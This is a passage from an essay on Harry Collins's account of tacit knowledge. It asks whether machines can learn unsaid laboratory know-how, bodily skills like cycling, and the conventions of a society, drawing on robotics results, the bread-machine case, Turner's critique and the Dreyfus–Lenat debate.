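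Some knowledge will surely always be unsaid, but this matters less than it may appear to. Human scientists face the same limit and still do new work. Someone who wants to build a particular laser needs only the few pieces of unsaid knowledge on which that laser depends, not all the unsaid knowledge in physics. The argument does suggest that a machine confined to reading would usually be behind the people doing the experiments. A machine that ran its own experiments would produce unsaid knowledge of its own, because some of its setups would work for reasons that neither it nor anyone else had noticed. It could at least keep a complete record of its settings, which Harrison's predecessors did not.

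### Interviewing the experts

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers interviewed experts to build expert systems, programs that stored an expert's knowledge as a long list of "if this, then that" rules. Collins examined this method with R. H. Green and R. C. Draper in a 1985 paper, "Where's the Expertise?", and his work on it used the growing of semiconductor crystals as a case. He objected that such programs rely on what experts can say about their knowledge, and collecting the rules of a craft is different from learning to practise it.

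Interviews are a reasonable way to collect knowledge that experts have never had occasion to list. They help much less with mismatched saliences, because the interviewer doesn't know what to ask, and they can't uncover what the expert has never noticed. For example, an interviewer in 1970 could have spent a month with the laser builders and come away with no rule about the top lead.

People have sometimes identified the unsaid knowledge in a craft and built it into a machine. The management writers Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi describe how the developers of a home bread-making machine worked out how bakers knead dough and reproduced it mechanically. Collins accepts the case but thinks Nonaka and Takeuchi wrongly concluded from it that all tacit knowledge could be made explicit with a bit more effort.

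Neural networks don't need people to write the rules, but they still need material to learn from. A network trained on what experts have written has some of the same limits as the interviewer. But it can learn from a great many experts, including those who complained in print or online about what went wrong, and one person's passing complaint may include something another never thought to mention.

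### What a written test can show

The Virology Capabilities Test of 2025 uses written questions to test language models on practical troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Its developers also tested virologists, giving each one questions matched to their own area. The virologists averaged about 22%, while the best model at the time scored about 44% and beat the great majority of them. The matching matters because a specialist in one group of viruses may know little of the tricks needed to work with another, so a model could beat the wrong specialist without knowing much.

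If a model does well on questions of this kind, and the answers are not in any textbook, then either it learned them from another written source or it worked them out from other things it had learned. The difference hardly matters in practice, because in both cases the model supplied something that experts had left out of the standard texts. A good score is therefore evidence against the idea that leaving relational knowledge out of textbooks prevents machines from learning it.

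A written test cannot include knowledge that nobody has recognised yet, because whoever writes a question about a laboratory trick must first have noticed the trick and put it into words. Nobody could have written a question about the top lead while builders were still copying it blindly, and by the time someone could, the hardest part of the problem had already been solved.

Writing the question also makes the problem easier, because the writer picks out the relevant facts. "The laser arcs, and the top lead is fourteen inches long. What is wrong?" is much easier than the problem on the bench, where the lead was one of a hundred things that looked fine. A builder who telephoned for help would have described the gas, the voltage and the electrodes, but not the lead, so the person at the other end would have had to ask about it to find the fault. A test that gives the model a short, incomplete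 report and requires it to request further details would come closer to this than a test that supplies every relevant fact.

Writing a correct answer is also different from putting the right amount of grease on a thread, and only a trial with novices at the bench could show how far good advice makes up for the difference. A more demanding test of unsaid knowledge would put a model in the Glasgow group's position, with a piece of apparatus that fails for reasons the testers themselves do not know. The model could ask questions, look through a camera and order changes. If the apparatus began to work, the model would have found something that no expert could have told it.

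## Can a machine learn bodily skill?

Putting the right amount of grease on a thread is a somatic skill, which people cannot learn from a description because of limits on their speed and attention. Collins (2007), in *Bicycling on the Moon*, concluded that these limits do not affect whether the same knowledge can be put into a machine.

His 2010 book adds a second reason why a bodily skill may stay tacit. Somatic-limit tacit knowledge is skill that people could exercise by following a description if they were quick enough. Somatic-affordance tacit knowledge depends on the material of the human body and brain, such as the stretch of a tendon. A faster computer overcomes the limit on speed, but it may do little to reproduce skills that depend on the body's material.

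### Too slow for the instructions

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described how people learn to drive. A novice changes gear at the speed the instructor gave. Later the driver listens to the engine, and an expert takes in whole traffic situations and may arrive at work remembering nothing of the journey. Collins accepts that people do many things better once they stop attending to the rules, but he doubts that every skill develops this way. Someone learning to balance on a bicycle never has a useful rule to start from, and people say tongue-twisters better when they pay close attention.

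People also produce the same result in different ways. Skilled copy typists type nonsense almost as fast as meaningful text, whereas Collins, who types his own thoughts accurately, finds nonsense nearly impossible to copy. Collins again takes this as a fact about people. Thornton objects in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that the typist's own knowledge stays the same, but this doesn't bear on whether a robot can type.

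Collins makes the same argument about chess. Dreyfus had said that no computer would beat a grandmaster, because nobody could write down how grandmasters see the board. IBM's Deep Blue then beat the world champion in 1997, mostly by calculating a few moves further ahead than a person can. Dreyfus replied that he had been talking about programs that imitated human play, but granted that he "had no right to talk of necessity". Collins says that human players given a hundred years for each move would calculate too, because they would win more games. If playing chess well means winning, the human way of playing is a substitute for calculation that people use because they are short of time.

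### The bicycle rule in numbers

Polanyi's formula for cycling, r ∼ v²/α, gives only a proportion. The full version for a steady turn is

r = v²/(g tan θ)

where r is the radius, v the speed, θ the angle of lean from the vertical and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s² on Earth. Gravity tends to tip a leaning bicycle further over. Riding in a curve tends to tip it back up, because the tyres push it sideways at the ground while most of the weight is higher up. For a bicycle and rider of mass m whose weight is centred a distance h from the ground contact, the two effects cancel when mgh sin θ equals (mv²/r)h cos θ. The mass and the distance drop out, which leaves the formula.

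At 5 m/s, an easy cycling pace, with 10 degrees of lean, g tan θ is about 1.73 m/s², so the radius r of the curve is 25/1.73, or about 14.5 metres. Doubling the speed increases the radius to about 58 metres. Doubling the lean instead reduces it to about 7 metres. Polanyi used the angle itself instead of its tangent, which makes little difference at small angles.

The formula gives the curve that holds a lean steady. A rider who wants to come upright has to steer more tightly than that and then straighten out as the lean shrinks. A robot that followed the formula exactly would keep circling at a 10-degree lean. To ride anywhere, it would also need a rule for how sharply and how soon to correct.

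Stephen Gourlay (2005), in *Tacit Knowledge: Unpacking the Motor Skills Metaphor*, goes further and says that Polanyi was wrong about how cyclists ride. He cites a 1988 study in which Doyle examined the marks that wet tyres left on dry ground. The marks showed that in a quick turn the front wheel first moves briefly away from the turn, which makes the bicycle lean into it, though most riders believe they start by steering the way they want to go. So Polanyi had not discovered the rule that cyclists tacitly follow, if they follow one at all. This objection is serious for Polanyi but less so for Collins, who needs only a description that some machine could use. The wheel's first movement doesn't contradict the formula either, since the formula applies once the bicycle has settled into its turn.

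A person can't ride by the formula, even with the extra rule, because a bicycle falls too quickly. If we treat the rider and bicycle as a weight balanced one metre above the ground, an uncorrected lean of 1 degree on Earth grows to 10 degrees in slightly under a second. Nobody can measure an angle, work out a radius and turn the handlebars in that time.

Collins answers by imagining the bicycle somewhere with weaker gravity. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth of ours, the same fall takes a little over two seconds, which is probably still too little time for a rider to work through a formula. His 2010 book uses a small asteroid with almost no gravity, which suits the argument better. If gravity were a ten-thousandth of the Earth's, the fall would take about a minute and a half, and the rider could consult a booklet and adjust the handlebars step by step. The rider would have to go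 very slowly, because a bicycle moving at 5 m/s would escape the gravity of a rocky asteroid that small. Collins says that a brain working about a million times faster would do just as well on Earth.

Computers are already fast enough to balance a bicycle. In 2011 the Japanese robot builder Masahiko Yamaguchi showed a small humanoid robot riding one, using a gyroscope to sense its lean and turning the handlebars to correct it. The robot did not have to deal with traffic, but for balance alone, Collins was right that the obstacle was our reaction time.

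### What the body is made of

Speed would not solve every problem of this sort. Collins asks how one might sort stones as a sieve does, but without using one. If the stones are round, a machine could measure each one and put it in the right pile. If they are long and thin, like spaghetti, whether they fall through depends on their shapes and surfaces, how hard someone shakes the sieve, and for how long. Calculating the result would take far more work than shaking the sieve.

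He takes another example from A. K. Dewdney, a Canadian computer scientist who wrote about simple physical devices that solve problems. Suppose someone wants to connect many towns with the shortest length of road. The calculation soon becomes unmanageable as the number of towns grows. But if one puts a pin for each town between two sheets of clear plastic and dips them in soap solution, a film forms at once that joins the pins by a short route, though Dewdney warned that it may not be the shortest.

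A human body may save calculation in the same way. A tendon with the right stretch absorbs a jolt before the brain has registered it, while a robot with stiff metal legs would have to sense the jolt and compute a response. Gourlay describes a school of movement research that explains much of our coordination this way. It holds that people switch from walking to running because of how their legs, muscles and the ground interact, without a stored program triggering the change. The older school, which compared the body to a computer, had trouble explaining how anyone could control an arm, since by one estimate the arm's muscles have 2,600 separately adjustable units. If the newer school is right, a robot's builders have to get its springs and weights right as well as its software.

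Collins infers that some bodily skills might be beyond any machine made of metal and plastic, but only because of the material, just as nobody could build a moon rocket out of ice. He thinks a football-playing machine would be very hard to make, even ignoring its interactions with the other twenty-one players, though perhaps someone will make one some day. He sees no barrier in principle, because in this respect people are animals, and animals are complicated mechanisms.

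One of Collins's practical doubts is out of date. He wrote in 2010 that brains can see patterns in a game of chess but that "we cannot make such things using silicon technology". In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, a neural network trained by playing against itself, beat a leading conventional chess program while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second, because it had learned to judge which positions were promising. Its patterns may differ from a grandmaster's, but it showed that judging a position well does not require brain tissue. It is therefore hard to know in advance whether a skill that seems to depend on the material of the body really does.

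### The bread machine

The best-known claim that a craftsman's bodily skill was put into a machine comes from Nonaka and Takeuchi. In their account, the Japanese company Matsushita was developing a home bread-making machine in the 1980s, but the dough kept coming out wrong. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, trained with the head baker of an Osaka hotel and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. The engineers then added ribs inside the machine that had a similar effect. Nonaka and Takeuchi argue that this made the baker's tacit knowledge explicit and put it into the machine and its manual.

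Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, baked bread with and without a machine to test whether it had captured the baker's knowledge, and analysed the actions in each case. They found that the machine copied only the physical side of a few of the baker's actions, ones that repeated movements can reproduce. People still have to buy suitable flour, measure it, understand the manual and judge the loaf. Collins and Ribeiro call the machine a "social prosthesis" because the household makes up for what it lacks, as the rest of the body does for an artificial leg. They say Matsushita rearranged the work so that a simpler device would do, rather than capturing the baker's knowledge.

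Collins and Ribeiro are surely right that the machine did not become a baker. A master baker can tell when a loaf is bad and change something the next day, whereas the machine will make the same bad loaf for as long as someone keeps filling it. But they seem to go too far in denying that any tacit knowledge was made explicit. The twisting stretch was part of the baker's skill, Tanaka noticed it, and the ribs made a difference. By the definitions in Collins's later book, building a machine that does the stretching makes that part of the skill explicit. Collins's 2011 view of the baker is more generous than the "few" actions of 2007, though the later remark is about what machines could do and the earlier one is about what a particular machine did.

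People still dispute whether a machine can learn to judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal. A system with a camera could be trained on labelled photographs to reject burnt loaves. But whether a dense, sour loaf is a failure depends on what the customers want, which a machine could not learn by getting better at kneading.

### Robots in 2025

In 2025, Yuntao Ma and colleagues at ETH Zurich published results for a four-legged robot that plays badminton with a racket on a mechanical arm. The robot learned in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries movements, receives a score for each attempt, and adjusts to make high-scoring movements more likely. Cameras work poorly on a running robot, so the team included realistic camera errors in the simulation. In friendly rallies with people, which are much easier than a match, the robot returned up to ten shots in a row.

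Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that its table-tennis arm, trained largely in simulation, won 13 of 29 matches against people it had not played before. It beat all the beginners, won 55% of its matches against intermediate players and lost every match against advanced ones. It had particular trouble with fast balls and heavy spin. Fast calculation doesn't remove every limit on speed, because the robot still has to detect the ball and get the bat there in time.

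Household work is slower but less predictable. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a neural network that controls a wheeled robot with two arms. Its training data included about 400 hours of recordings of such robots working in around a hundred homes, as well as data from other robots and pictures and text from the web. The company then tested it in homes that were not in the training data, where the robot could put dishes in a sink, pick up clothes and tidy a bedroom. But it sometimes couldn't open drawers with unfamiliar handles, its arm sometimes blocked its view of a spill it was supposed to wipe, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away.

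Later in 2025 the company let a successor model practice on the job, learning from its own attempts and from people's corrections. This roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks, and one robot made espresso drinks for thirteen hours. Robots were still unreliable on long chores. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in fifty simulated household tasks, the winning entry built on π0.5 and scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. Entrants knew the tasks beforehand and had 10,000 demonstrations to learn from.

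Ji Woong Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University trained a surgical robot by imitation, using recordings of people controlling it. Their 2025 experiment covered one stage of gallbladder removal, in which the surgeon clips and cuts the attached duct and artery. One network processed video and generated a plain-language instruction for the next step, and another turned the instruction into movements. If a grip slipped, the first network could generate a correction. The robot completed all seventeen steps on each of eight pig gallbladders without human help, though more slowly than a surgeon.

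The result is impressive because soft tissue differs from animal to animal. But the organs came from dead pigs, so they didn't bleed much or move with breathing. Eight successes in eight attempts are also consistent with a failure rate as high as about 30%, which no hospital would accept.

The household and surgical robots both relied mainly on cameras, with little or no sense of touch. People depend on touch more than they realise. In a demonstration by the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson, a woman whose fingertips he had numbed took several times as long to light a match, although she could see the matches clearly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 2025 that humanoid robots will not learn dexterity from video, because video does not record what the hands feel. The espresso robot suggests that sight can take a machine further than Brooks's argument might imply. Still, feeling for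 a slipping thread or judging a film of grease depends on information that a camera often misses. Human skin supplies it through thousands of receptors in each hand, and engineers have not yet built a substitute that is as sensitive and durable. This lack illustrates Collins's second problem, where the material matters.

His two categories explain less well why a robot that can open a hundred drawers fails at the next one. The robot has not had enough varied practice to cope with a new design, even though it reacts fast enough and its gripper could pull the handle. A person comes to an unfamiliar drawer with an ability developed over many years of handling objects, and a machine that succeeds in one laboratory has only a small part of that ability.

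### Skill without a body

A language model with no body can do much of the work that precedes a bodily skill. It can state the bicycle formula, calculate the 14.5 metres and write a program that reads a gyroscope and turns the handlebars. It can also help train a robot. In 2024 a team led from the University of Pennsylvania used GPT-4 to write the scoring rules for a simulated robot dog and to choose how much to vary conditions such as friction during training. The resulting controller let a real robot dog balance and walk on a yoga ball. Nobody had to give GPT-4 a human expert's rules for balancing.

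Yet the controller, not GPT-4, learned to balance. It practised in a simulator that other people had built, and it needed the dog's sensors and motors to use what it had learned. Simulated practice works best where engineers understand the physics well, as they do for stiff legs on firm ground. Cloth, dough and wet tissue are harder to simulate, which is one reason robots that handle them still learn mostly from real demonstrations. A system that can only read and write must therefore get somebody to build and run a robot, or instruct people who do the work by hand.

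### How much "in principle" is worth

The robots support Collins's claim that a machine can learn a bodily skill even when people cannot learn it from written instructions. Machines have now balanced bicycles, returned shuttlecocks and clipped arteries, and their builders did not first need to extract a complete set of rules from an expert. The evidence is weaker for skills that depend on fine touch, where the claim has been little tested. The claim would also be difficult to refute because it concerns what is possible in principle, so Collins could attribute any failure to engineering.

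He was less accurate about the difficulty. In his 2010 book, he wrote that skills that are tacit because of human limits are generally easy to automate. This is true of copy typing and, with a gyroscope, of balancing a bicycle, but returning a fast ball with heavy spin took decades of work, and the best players still beat the robots. The results all date from 2025 or earlier, so they show the least that robots can do now.

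Collins likens learning to ride a bicycle to a weightlifter's growing muscles, a physical change that nobody can pass on by sending a message. Each person has to practice. This comparison tends to obscure an advantage of machines. Once one robot has learned a skill, an engineer can copy the trained network to every robot of the same design. The copy works less well in a robot with longer arms or a different camera, which usually needs some practice too.

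## Why did Collins think machines could not learn what belongs to a society?

For decades, Collins argued that even a robot able to balance a bicycle could not learn to ride it among other people. He developed the argument when most computers followed rules that programmers had written, and part of it depends on computers working that way.

The argument has five steps:

1. The right thing to do depends on the social situation.
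2. Situations vary endlessly and conventions change without notice, so nobody can list what is right in each case.
3. People manage anyway because they live in the society and pick up its conventions as they go.
4. Machines do not live in the society.
5. Machines therefore fail at polimorphic actions, whose movements must change with the social situation.

### Riding in traffic

In his 2010 book, Collins describes a cyclist at a busy junction who has to make eye contact with a driver in a way that secures safe passage without provoking an unwanted response. The right way to do this in Amsterdam may not work in Delhi. In the article that Knowledge Problem quotes, Collins calls collective knowledge the one real mystery left in the subject.

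Walking in a crowd raises the same problem, as Taber notes in his review of the book. How close people can walk to a stranger without seeming rude or threatening varies from place to place. No written code covers it, and the accepted distance changes over the years. An engineer could measure the distances people keep in one city and put them in a table, but the table would slowly go out of date. It also would not cover what a machine should do if the stranger were a lost child.

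Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, recalls legitimate rule-breaking as one of the things the computers of the 1990s could not understand. Suppose a cyclist stops at a red light whose sensor does not detect bicycles. After a while she looks around and rides through, and most people watching would think this reasonable. A programmer could add a rule to treat any light that stays red for three minutes as a stop sign. But a temporary light at roadworks may stay red that long because the single lane is long, and a cyclist who set off would meet oncoming cars. The programmer could add an exception for roadworks, but then a workman might wave the cyclist through, and the programmer would have to specify who counts as a workman and what counts as waving. Each new rule needs a judgement about when it applies, a point Collins took from Wittgenstein.

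People learn what belongs to a society by living in it. A cyclist who moves to Delhi gets honked at, copies the other riders, and after some months rides more or less as they do. Collins compares a person to a thermometer in a liquid. A person's fluency in a language depends on the speakers around them, just as the thermometer's reading depends on the liquid.

In *Keeping the Collectivity in Mind?*, a debate with the philosopher Andy Clark and with Jeff Shrager, Collins accepts Clark's idea that a person's mind can extend into objects outside the head, such as a notebook. But he considers the relationship asymmetrical, because the notebook helps its owner think but not the other way round. Machines are part of society in the sense that people use them all day, but on this view they are no more members of it than the notebook is.

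### Programs that followed rules

Collins made his main case against programmed AI in *Artificial Experts* (1990), which examined the expert systems of the time. He says programmers were describing social life from the outside, whether they took their rules from experts or from their own understanding of the world. Members of a group act from the inside, using what he calls "actors' categories", the terms in which they themselves see what they are doing. For example, a visitor to an office may record that people knock on some doors and not on others. The people who work there decide whether to knock because they see a colleague who is busy, or a manager who minds being interrupted.

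Such programs could still give good advice. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics. In a 1979 evaluation, specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis cases without knowing which came from MYCIN and which from Stanford doctors. They found MYCIN's acceptable 65% of the time, against 62.5% for the best of the doctors. Collins can explain this result, because a doctor, not MYCIN, examined the patient, decided what to report in answer to the program's questions, and judged whether its advice made sense. People made up for what the program lacked, as a household does for a bread machine.

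Collins argued that people do this even for a pocket calculator. Suppose a woman who is 5 feet 9 inches tall wants to know her height in centimetres. She multiplies 69 by 2.54 on a calculator, which shows 175.26. She tells people 175, because nobody gives their height to a tenth of a millimetre. The calculator did the multiplication, but she knew how exact an answer people want. Taber reports Collins's remark that chanting multiplication tables made him no better at arithmetic than having them inscribed on his forehead would have done. Taber replies that knowing the tables is necessary for arithmetic, though not sufficient. He is surely right about the pupil, but Collins's remark is more persuasive about the calculator, which can multiply perfectly but can't determine when to round.

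Tests of ordinary understanding seemed to support Collins for a long time. In 2012 the computer scientist Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed a test using sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The program has to say what is too big. If "big" is changed to "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. At a contest in New York in 2016, the best program got 58% of the questions right, while people usually score above 90%. Collins cites the contest and calls the machines' performance abject.

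The programs of 2016 did fail on questions of this type, but that is weak evidence about collective knowledge in particular, because the sizes of trophies and suitcases are not a matter of custom. By about 2020, language models scored around 90% on such questions, which suggests that the problem was how people had built the earlier programs.

### Socialness

In 1998 Collins gave the name "socialness" to what he thought machines lacked, and defined it as "the capacity to attain social fluency in one or more cultures". He suggested that it is a basic human characteristic, like consciousness, and proposed "applied meta-sociology", a study of what things with and without socialness can do.

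The definition of socialness refers to a capacity to become fluent, so a newborn baby has socialness before it has learned any manners. A program that stored ten thousand correct greetings might lack it, because the program could not learn the greetings of a country its programmers had never visited. Testing whether a machine can learn new conventions is better than counting how many it already handles. Fluency also includes following rules in Wittgenstein's sense, which means knowing how to apply a rule in a case nobody foresaw.

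Socialness is less useful as an explanation. Saying that a computer cannot become socially fluent because it lacks socialness repeats the claim. The term describes an ability that people have, and Collins still needs a reason to think that only people can have it.

Collins calls his claim that only people can have the knowledge that belongs to a society "social Cartesianism". The seventeenth-century philosopher René Descartes held that humans differ completely from animals and machines because they have a rational soul. Collins also separates humans from animals and machines, but he does so because he thinks only humans develop and share a culture through a natural language. A dog that lives with a family for fifteen years may learn when dinner is, but it will never share the family's ideas about how people should behave at the table.

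Taber suspects that Collins underestimates other species. In 1999 Andrew Whiten and other primatologists listed 39 behaviours, including forms of tool use and grooming, that were customary in some chimpanzee communities and absent in others for reasons their surroundings did not explain. So learning the ways of one's group may not be uniquely human, though nothing known in chimpanzees comes close to a human language. Either way, we can learn little about machines from a comparison with animals. The dog's case shows that living among people is not enough to learn their ways, but not what else a learner would need.

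### The individual as a parasite

Collins describes the individual as a parasite on society. He thinks the knowledge is quite literally located in the collectivity, and that each person who draws on it is only a "temporary and leaky repository". In the passages that Taber quotes, Collins says that all the brains linked by speech make up one big neural net, a larger version of the one inside a single head. He argues that the distance between people is no objection, because the distances between brain cells are also huge on an atomic scale.

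Taber finds this intriguing but unconvincing. A parasite's host could live without it, but a society could not exist without individuals. He adds that if some people feed on society, others must supply what they feed on. He prefers to compare people to the cells of a body, which depend on the whole and also make it up. He also thinks that brains are connected much more loosely than brain cells are. Brain cells pass signals to each other directly, whereas people have to put their thoughts into speech, writing or gestures, which others must interpret and often misunderstand.

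Taber's comparison with cells seems better, since everyone who speaks English does a little to keep it going. But Collins can still say that English would hardly change if any one speaker left.

Neither picture rules out machines. A parasite can be made of different material from its host, as long as it can feed on the host. Collins says that human brains "afford parasitism", meaning that something about them makes parasitism possible, but he admits he does not know in detail how people acquire the knowledge. If a society is one big neural net, it is hard to see why an artificial net could never join it.

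### Turner's objection

The American social theorist Stephen Turner denies that there is any such collective thing to join. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, Turner (2013) argues that Collins confuses "social" with "collective". Collins's evidence shows the social fact that people learn from dealing with one another. He also takes it as evidence of a collective fact, that a group has something beyond what its members have, but that claim needs separate evidence.

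Turner traces the mistake to neo-Kantian philosophy, a movement of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, which popularized the idea that members of a group share presuppositions. Suppose a cyclist raises a hand and a driver understands that she is thanking him. A philosopher may say that this exchange makes sense only if both presuppose that a raised hand means thanks. It is easy to move from this logical claim to the factual claim that the presupposition exists somewhere and that the cyclist and the driver each have a copy of it.

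Turner thinks each person forms their own habits. He told Elizabeth Shove and Manuel Baeriswyl, in *An Interview with Stephen Turner* (2025), that he wanted to explain how people acquire practices without "some kind of magical mental transmission". Baseball players form habits by playing. People also perform rituals together and orient themselves to the same objects, so their behaviour fits together without a common mental state. On a road, the shared objects would include the painted lines, the signals and the other vehicles. Two cyclists who ride well in Rome may have learned from different near misses and may have quite different things in their heads.

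Turner's account also explains why people notice a convention mainly when something goes wrong. He once had a Chinese head of department who would sometimes fall silent in the middle of a conversation. Turner assumed he had been unclear and put his point more forcefully, and the man became even more silent. Turner eventually learned from a travel guide that Chinese people reacted with silence when they did not like what they were hearing. So this convention could be put into a sentence. Collins could answer that a reader would not learn from the sentence which silences mean disapproval and which mean that the other person is thinking.

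In *Making the Tacit Explicit* (2012), Turner argues that people who spell out a tacit assumption construct a statement for a particular audience, using their ability to understand other people, rather than retrieve a sentence already stored in their heads. If Turner is right, an engineer who interviewed experts in the 1980s was collecting statements that the experts had composed for an engineer. Turner and Collins would both expect a program made of such statements to fail, although they disagree about what it would be missing.

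Turner directs his objection at social theory, but it also applies to machines. If learning to ride in Rome meant gaining access to something the people of Rome own jointly, a machine might be shut out because it was not one of them. If it means building habits that work well enough with everybody else's, the machine needs to see what people do, try things itself, and find out how people respond. It wouldn't need the same habits as any human rider, since on Turner's account human riders' habits differ too. A machine with enough feedback would therefore face no special barrier.

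A principle that Turner attributes to Collins himself supports this. If one thing can do another's job, that doesn't show whether the two work the same way inside. Collins uses the principle to separate machines from people, but it also applies to two people who can both ride in Rome. They can do each other's job, and that doesn't show that they share anything inside.

Turner's objection removes a barrier in principle, but practical ones remain. Enough feedback may be hard to get. A recording of traffic shows how cyclists and drivers treat one another, but not how they would have treated the machine. The right feedback may also be slow and faint, as when people are too polite to mention a blunder and simply stop inviting the person who made it. Turner also relies on a human ability to understand others that he doesn't reduce to rules or concepts, and he doesn't explain how to build it.

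### The comparison with gravity

Collins's best defence of the collective is his comparison with gravity, which Newton used to explain the tides and the orbits of planets without being able to say what it was. Collins made the comparison in his 2011 reply to Henry and Lowney, not in answer to Turner. He thinks using the social to explain things in this way ought to be the essence of sociology, but mostly isn't.

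Collins had noted the same dispute ten years earlier, in his 2001 paper on the sapphire measurements, where he called knowledge of this type the most philosophically contentious of the categories he used. Reductionists will say that the physics and chemistry of the body and brain will one day explain abilities such as speaking a language, while others believe these abilities are irreducibly social.

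Turner agrees that ways of doing things can be "very deeply rooted, and very difficult to describe". But he thinks treating a practice as a thing in its own right is a "premature stopping point" that avoids the question of how each person came to behave that way.

Collins is entitled to use the idea of the social before anyone has explained it, as Newton did with gravity, and sociologists could hardly work otherwise. But astronomers could use Newton's law to calculate an orbit and check it. Collins offers nothing so exact, although he does predict that machines outside a society will fail where its members succeed. If someone eventually explains the social, the explanation might also turn out to be Turner's, which involves only people, objects and habits. And even if Collins is right that the social is a force of its own, it does not follow that it acts only on humans, since gravity acts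 on stones as well as people.

### The premise about programming

The second step of the argument, that nobody can list what is right in every situation, still seems true. It counts against machines only if a machine can do nothing except what somebody has listed for it. Collins could reasonably assume that in 1990, when he was writing about expert systems, but it is not true of neural networks. Children learn the conventions of traffic even though nobody can list them all. Collins says in his 2024 paper that neural networks are far more promising than programmed AI, partly because they can keep learning from a society as it changes.

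The claim that machines do not live in the society does not depend on programming in the same way. A network may learn from a million examples without ever taking part in social life, where people can take offence at what it does. To keep his conclusion, Collins would have to show that taking part gives people something that no number of examples could replace.

Driverless cars now provide some evidence that machines can learn part of what belongs to a society. By 2025 Waymo was using them to carry paying passengers in several American cities. The cars rely on neural networks trained partly on records of human driving, so nobody had to write out how San Francisco's drivers negotiate a junction. A car that can drive among impatient people every day has learned a good part of what Collins said Polanyi had left out of his account of cycling.

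The cars did less well when the situation suddenly changed. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out many of San Francisco's traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dead light as a four-way stop, and they crossed thousands of such junctions. But the cars sometimes sent the company's staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that some cars stood still and blocked traffic. That year Waymo also made its cars more assertive, because very cautious driving did not work well on busy streets. Waymo's staff judged how assertive a car ought to be, which is part of what Collins says only members of a society can do.

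## Does competence in a language need a human body?

People learn many of their society's ways by talking to each other. If talk alone were enough, a machine could learn those ways without a human body, as long as people kept talking to it. Hubert Dreyfus thought a computer would need a body first. Collins argued with him about this from the early 1990s until Dreyfus died in 2017.

Collins and Dreyfus both thought that intelligence depends on tacit knowledge that nobody can get from written rules, but they disagreed about how people acquire it. In *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, Collins (2008) wrote that he emphasized embedding, or living among the members of a society, while Dreyfus emphasized embodying. He suggested that the debate might depend on how much of a body one needs to be embedded.

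### Dreyfus and the chair

Dreyfus made his case in a 1967 paper, "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent", and in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Many AI researchers at the time assumed that a computer could understand the world by storing facts and reasoning from them. Dreyfus drew on Heidegger and the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty to argue that people deal with things through their bodies long before they can state facts about them. He also pointed out that a skill can pass from one part of the body to another. For example, someone who has only written with a pen can write their name in wet sand with a toe, untidily but legibly, without working out the new movements.

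Dreyfus's best-known example is the chair. A programmer can tell a computer that a chair has a seat, a back and four legs. This description leaves out beanbags and swivel chairs, and adding them doesn't explain what all chairs have in common, which is that people sit on them. Sitting suits creatures that get tired, have knees that bend like ours, and have tables to eat at and lectures to listen to. Dreyfus concluded that a computer with no such body or life might store any number of facts about chairs without grasping what a chair is.

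### Madeleine

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, argued against Dreyfus. He ran Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts into a computer by hand, so he had reason to hope that a machine could manage without a body. His example was Madeleine, a patient whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985). Madeleine, who was about sixty when Sacks met her, had been blind and severely disabled from birth and had never used her hands. Others had read to her all her life, and she spoke fluently and knew a great many books. Lenat argued that if Madeleine could become fluent through conversation, so could a computer without a human-like body.

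Dreyfus replied that Madeleine did have a body. According to Guo (2026), in *The Body-Related Controversy in Embodied Cognition*, he argued that her body had an inside and an outside, and that she could move and respond to feelings, which a computer could not. In 2000 he widened his idea of the body to include technical aids such as a wheelchair. This made it easier to fit Madeleine into his account, but critics asked where such a body would end.

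Sacks's story partly supports both sides. Madeleine's hands had always been able to feel, although she had never used them to explore anything. With Sacks's encouragement she reached for a bagel, and she later modelled heads in clay. She was therefore very different from a box with a microphone, as Dreyfus said. But she was fluent before she ever picked anything up, as Lenat's argument requires. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one doctor's portrait of one patient. Collins and Evans (2015) admit in *Expertise Revisited I* that Sacks's account is not a reliable source for the argument, because he wrote it for a different purpose.

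### The community's body and the member's body

Collins sided with Lenat in a 1996 review of the later edition of Dreyfus's book. He accepted that people have the word "chair" because of how human bodies bend, but argued that this does not mean everyone who understands the word must be able to sit down. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) accepts what he calls the social embodiment thesis, that a language depends on the bodies of the community that made it. He rejects the individual embodiment thesis, that each member of the community needs such a body to learn the language.

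Collins used Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it, to illustrate the difference. Dreyfus thought the reason was the lion's body. A lion does not sit on chairs or go to conferences, so it would not share our concepts. In a passage that Collins and Evans reprint, Collins replied that the reason was the lion's company, since "the large majority of its friends and acquaintances had lion-like bodies". He thought a cub capable of conversation, if raised in a human family, would learn to talk about chairs as we do, despite its lion's body.

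Dreyfus's view implies that the cub, however well it talked, would still be missing something about chairs. Collins would say that it knew what a chair is much as a man who will never be pregnant knows what a maternity dress is for. Collins's answer is more plausible for most words, because people have done only a small part of what their language describes. But his example starts with a cub that can already hold a conversation, so it assumes the ability a computer would have to acquire.

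Collins thought that nobody could socialise computers, so he did not conclude that they were about to become intelligent. In a Turing Test, a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by their written answers. In his 2008 response, Collins still held that no machine would pass a well-designed test of this kind unless people found a way to embed machines in social life, and he added that "we have no idea how to do this".

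### Learning a trade by talking about it

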